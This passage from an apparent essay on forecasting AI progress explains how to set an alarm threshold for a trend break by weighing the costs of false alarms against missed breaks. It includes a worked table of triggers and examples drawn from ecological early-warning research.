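The 90% range allows only partly for another break, because the forecasters adjusted it using errors from 2022 to 2024, after growth had changed. A forecaster could keep this model for the continuing trend and add a second forecast for a change in reporting or in harm, weighted by the probability of that change.

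### Setting an alarm

Sempere complains that AI forecasts are rarely tied to specific decisions. Tying a forecast to a decision means choosing the probability of a break at which to act, and that depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If a false alarm costs C and a missed break costs L, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a break exceeds

C ÷ (C + L)

If the two errors are equally costly, this is 50%. If a missed break costs 30 times as much, it is about 3%.

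The usual 5% significance test does not account for these costs. It treats false alarms as the worse error, which Boettiger and Hastings call perilous when a missed warning could lead to catastrophe. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) likewise supports basing warnings on the decisions they inform.

The forecaster in the worked example can convert her threshold into the mid-year gain that triggers action. The results below assume a break rate of 10%.

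| Cost of a missed break, in false alarms | Act if the probability exceeds | Mid-year gain that triggers action | False alarms in years without a break | Breaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.7 | 0.7% | 30% |
| 10 | 9% | 10.7 | 7% | 15% |
| 30 | 3% | 9.3 | 19% | 9% |

Suppose a missed break does as much harm as 30 false alarms. Over 100 years with ten breaks, acting at 9.3 points would do about as much harm as 45 false alarms. Waiting for 12.7 points would do about as much harm as 90, almost all of it from three missed breaks. Acting at 9.3 points is better, but it would produce about 17 false alarms in that time, so people may well think it is failing.

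The alarm's trigger depends less on the guessed break rate than the original forecast did. If missing a break is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is 12.2 points with a break rate of 2% and 9.7 points with a rate of 20%. Forecasters who disagree tenfold about the break rate would choose triggers only 2.5 points apart. A CUSUM threshold can also take into account how bad each error is.

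These calculations assume that acting in time prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, L should be half as large, and the forecaster should wait for stronger evidence. She can also set separate thresholds for different responses. Ordering another test costs little, so it may be worth doing at a probability of 3%, while halting a project might require 50%.

Waiting for a second signal reduces false alarms but delays detection. In simulated cod populations, *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* counted a signal of recovery only if it lasted at least two years. With this rule, false alarms appeared in 7% of the populations that didn't recover, and the method still detected up to 83% of recoveries, though with less advance notice. The warnings could come decades ahead, so losing a year mattered little. With a yearly measure of AI progress, waiting for a second signal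 would delay detection by another year.
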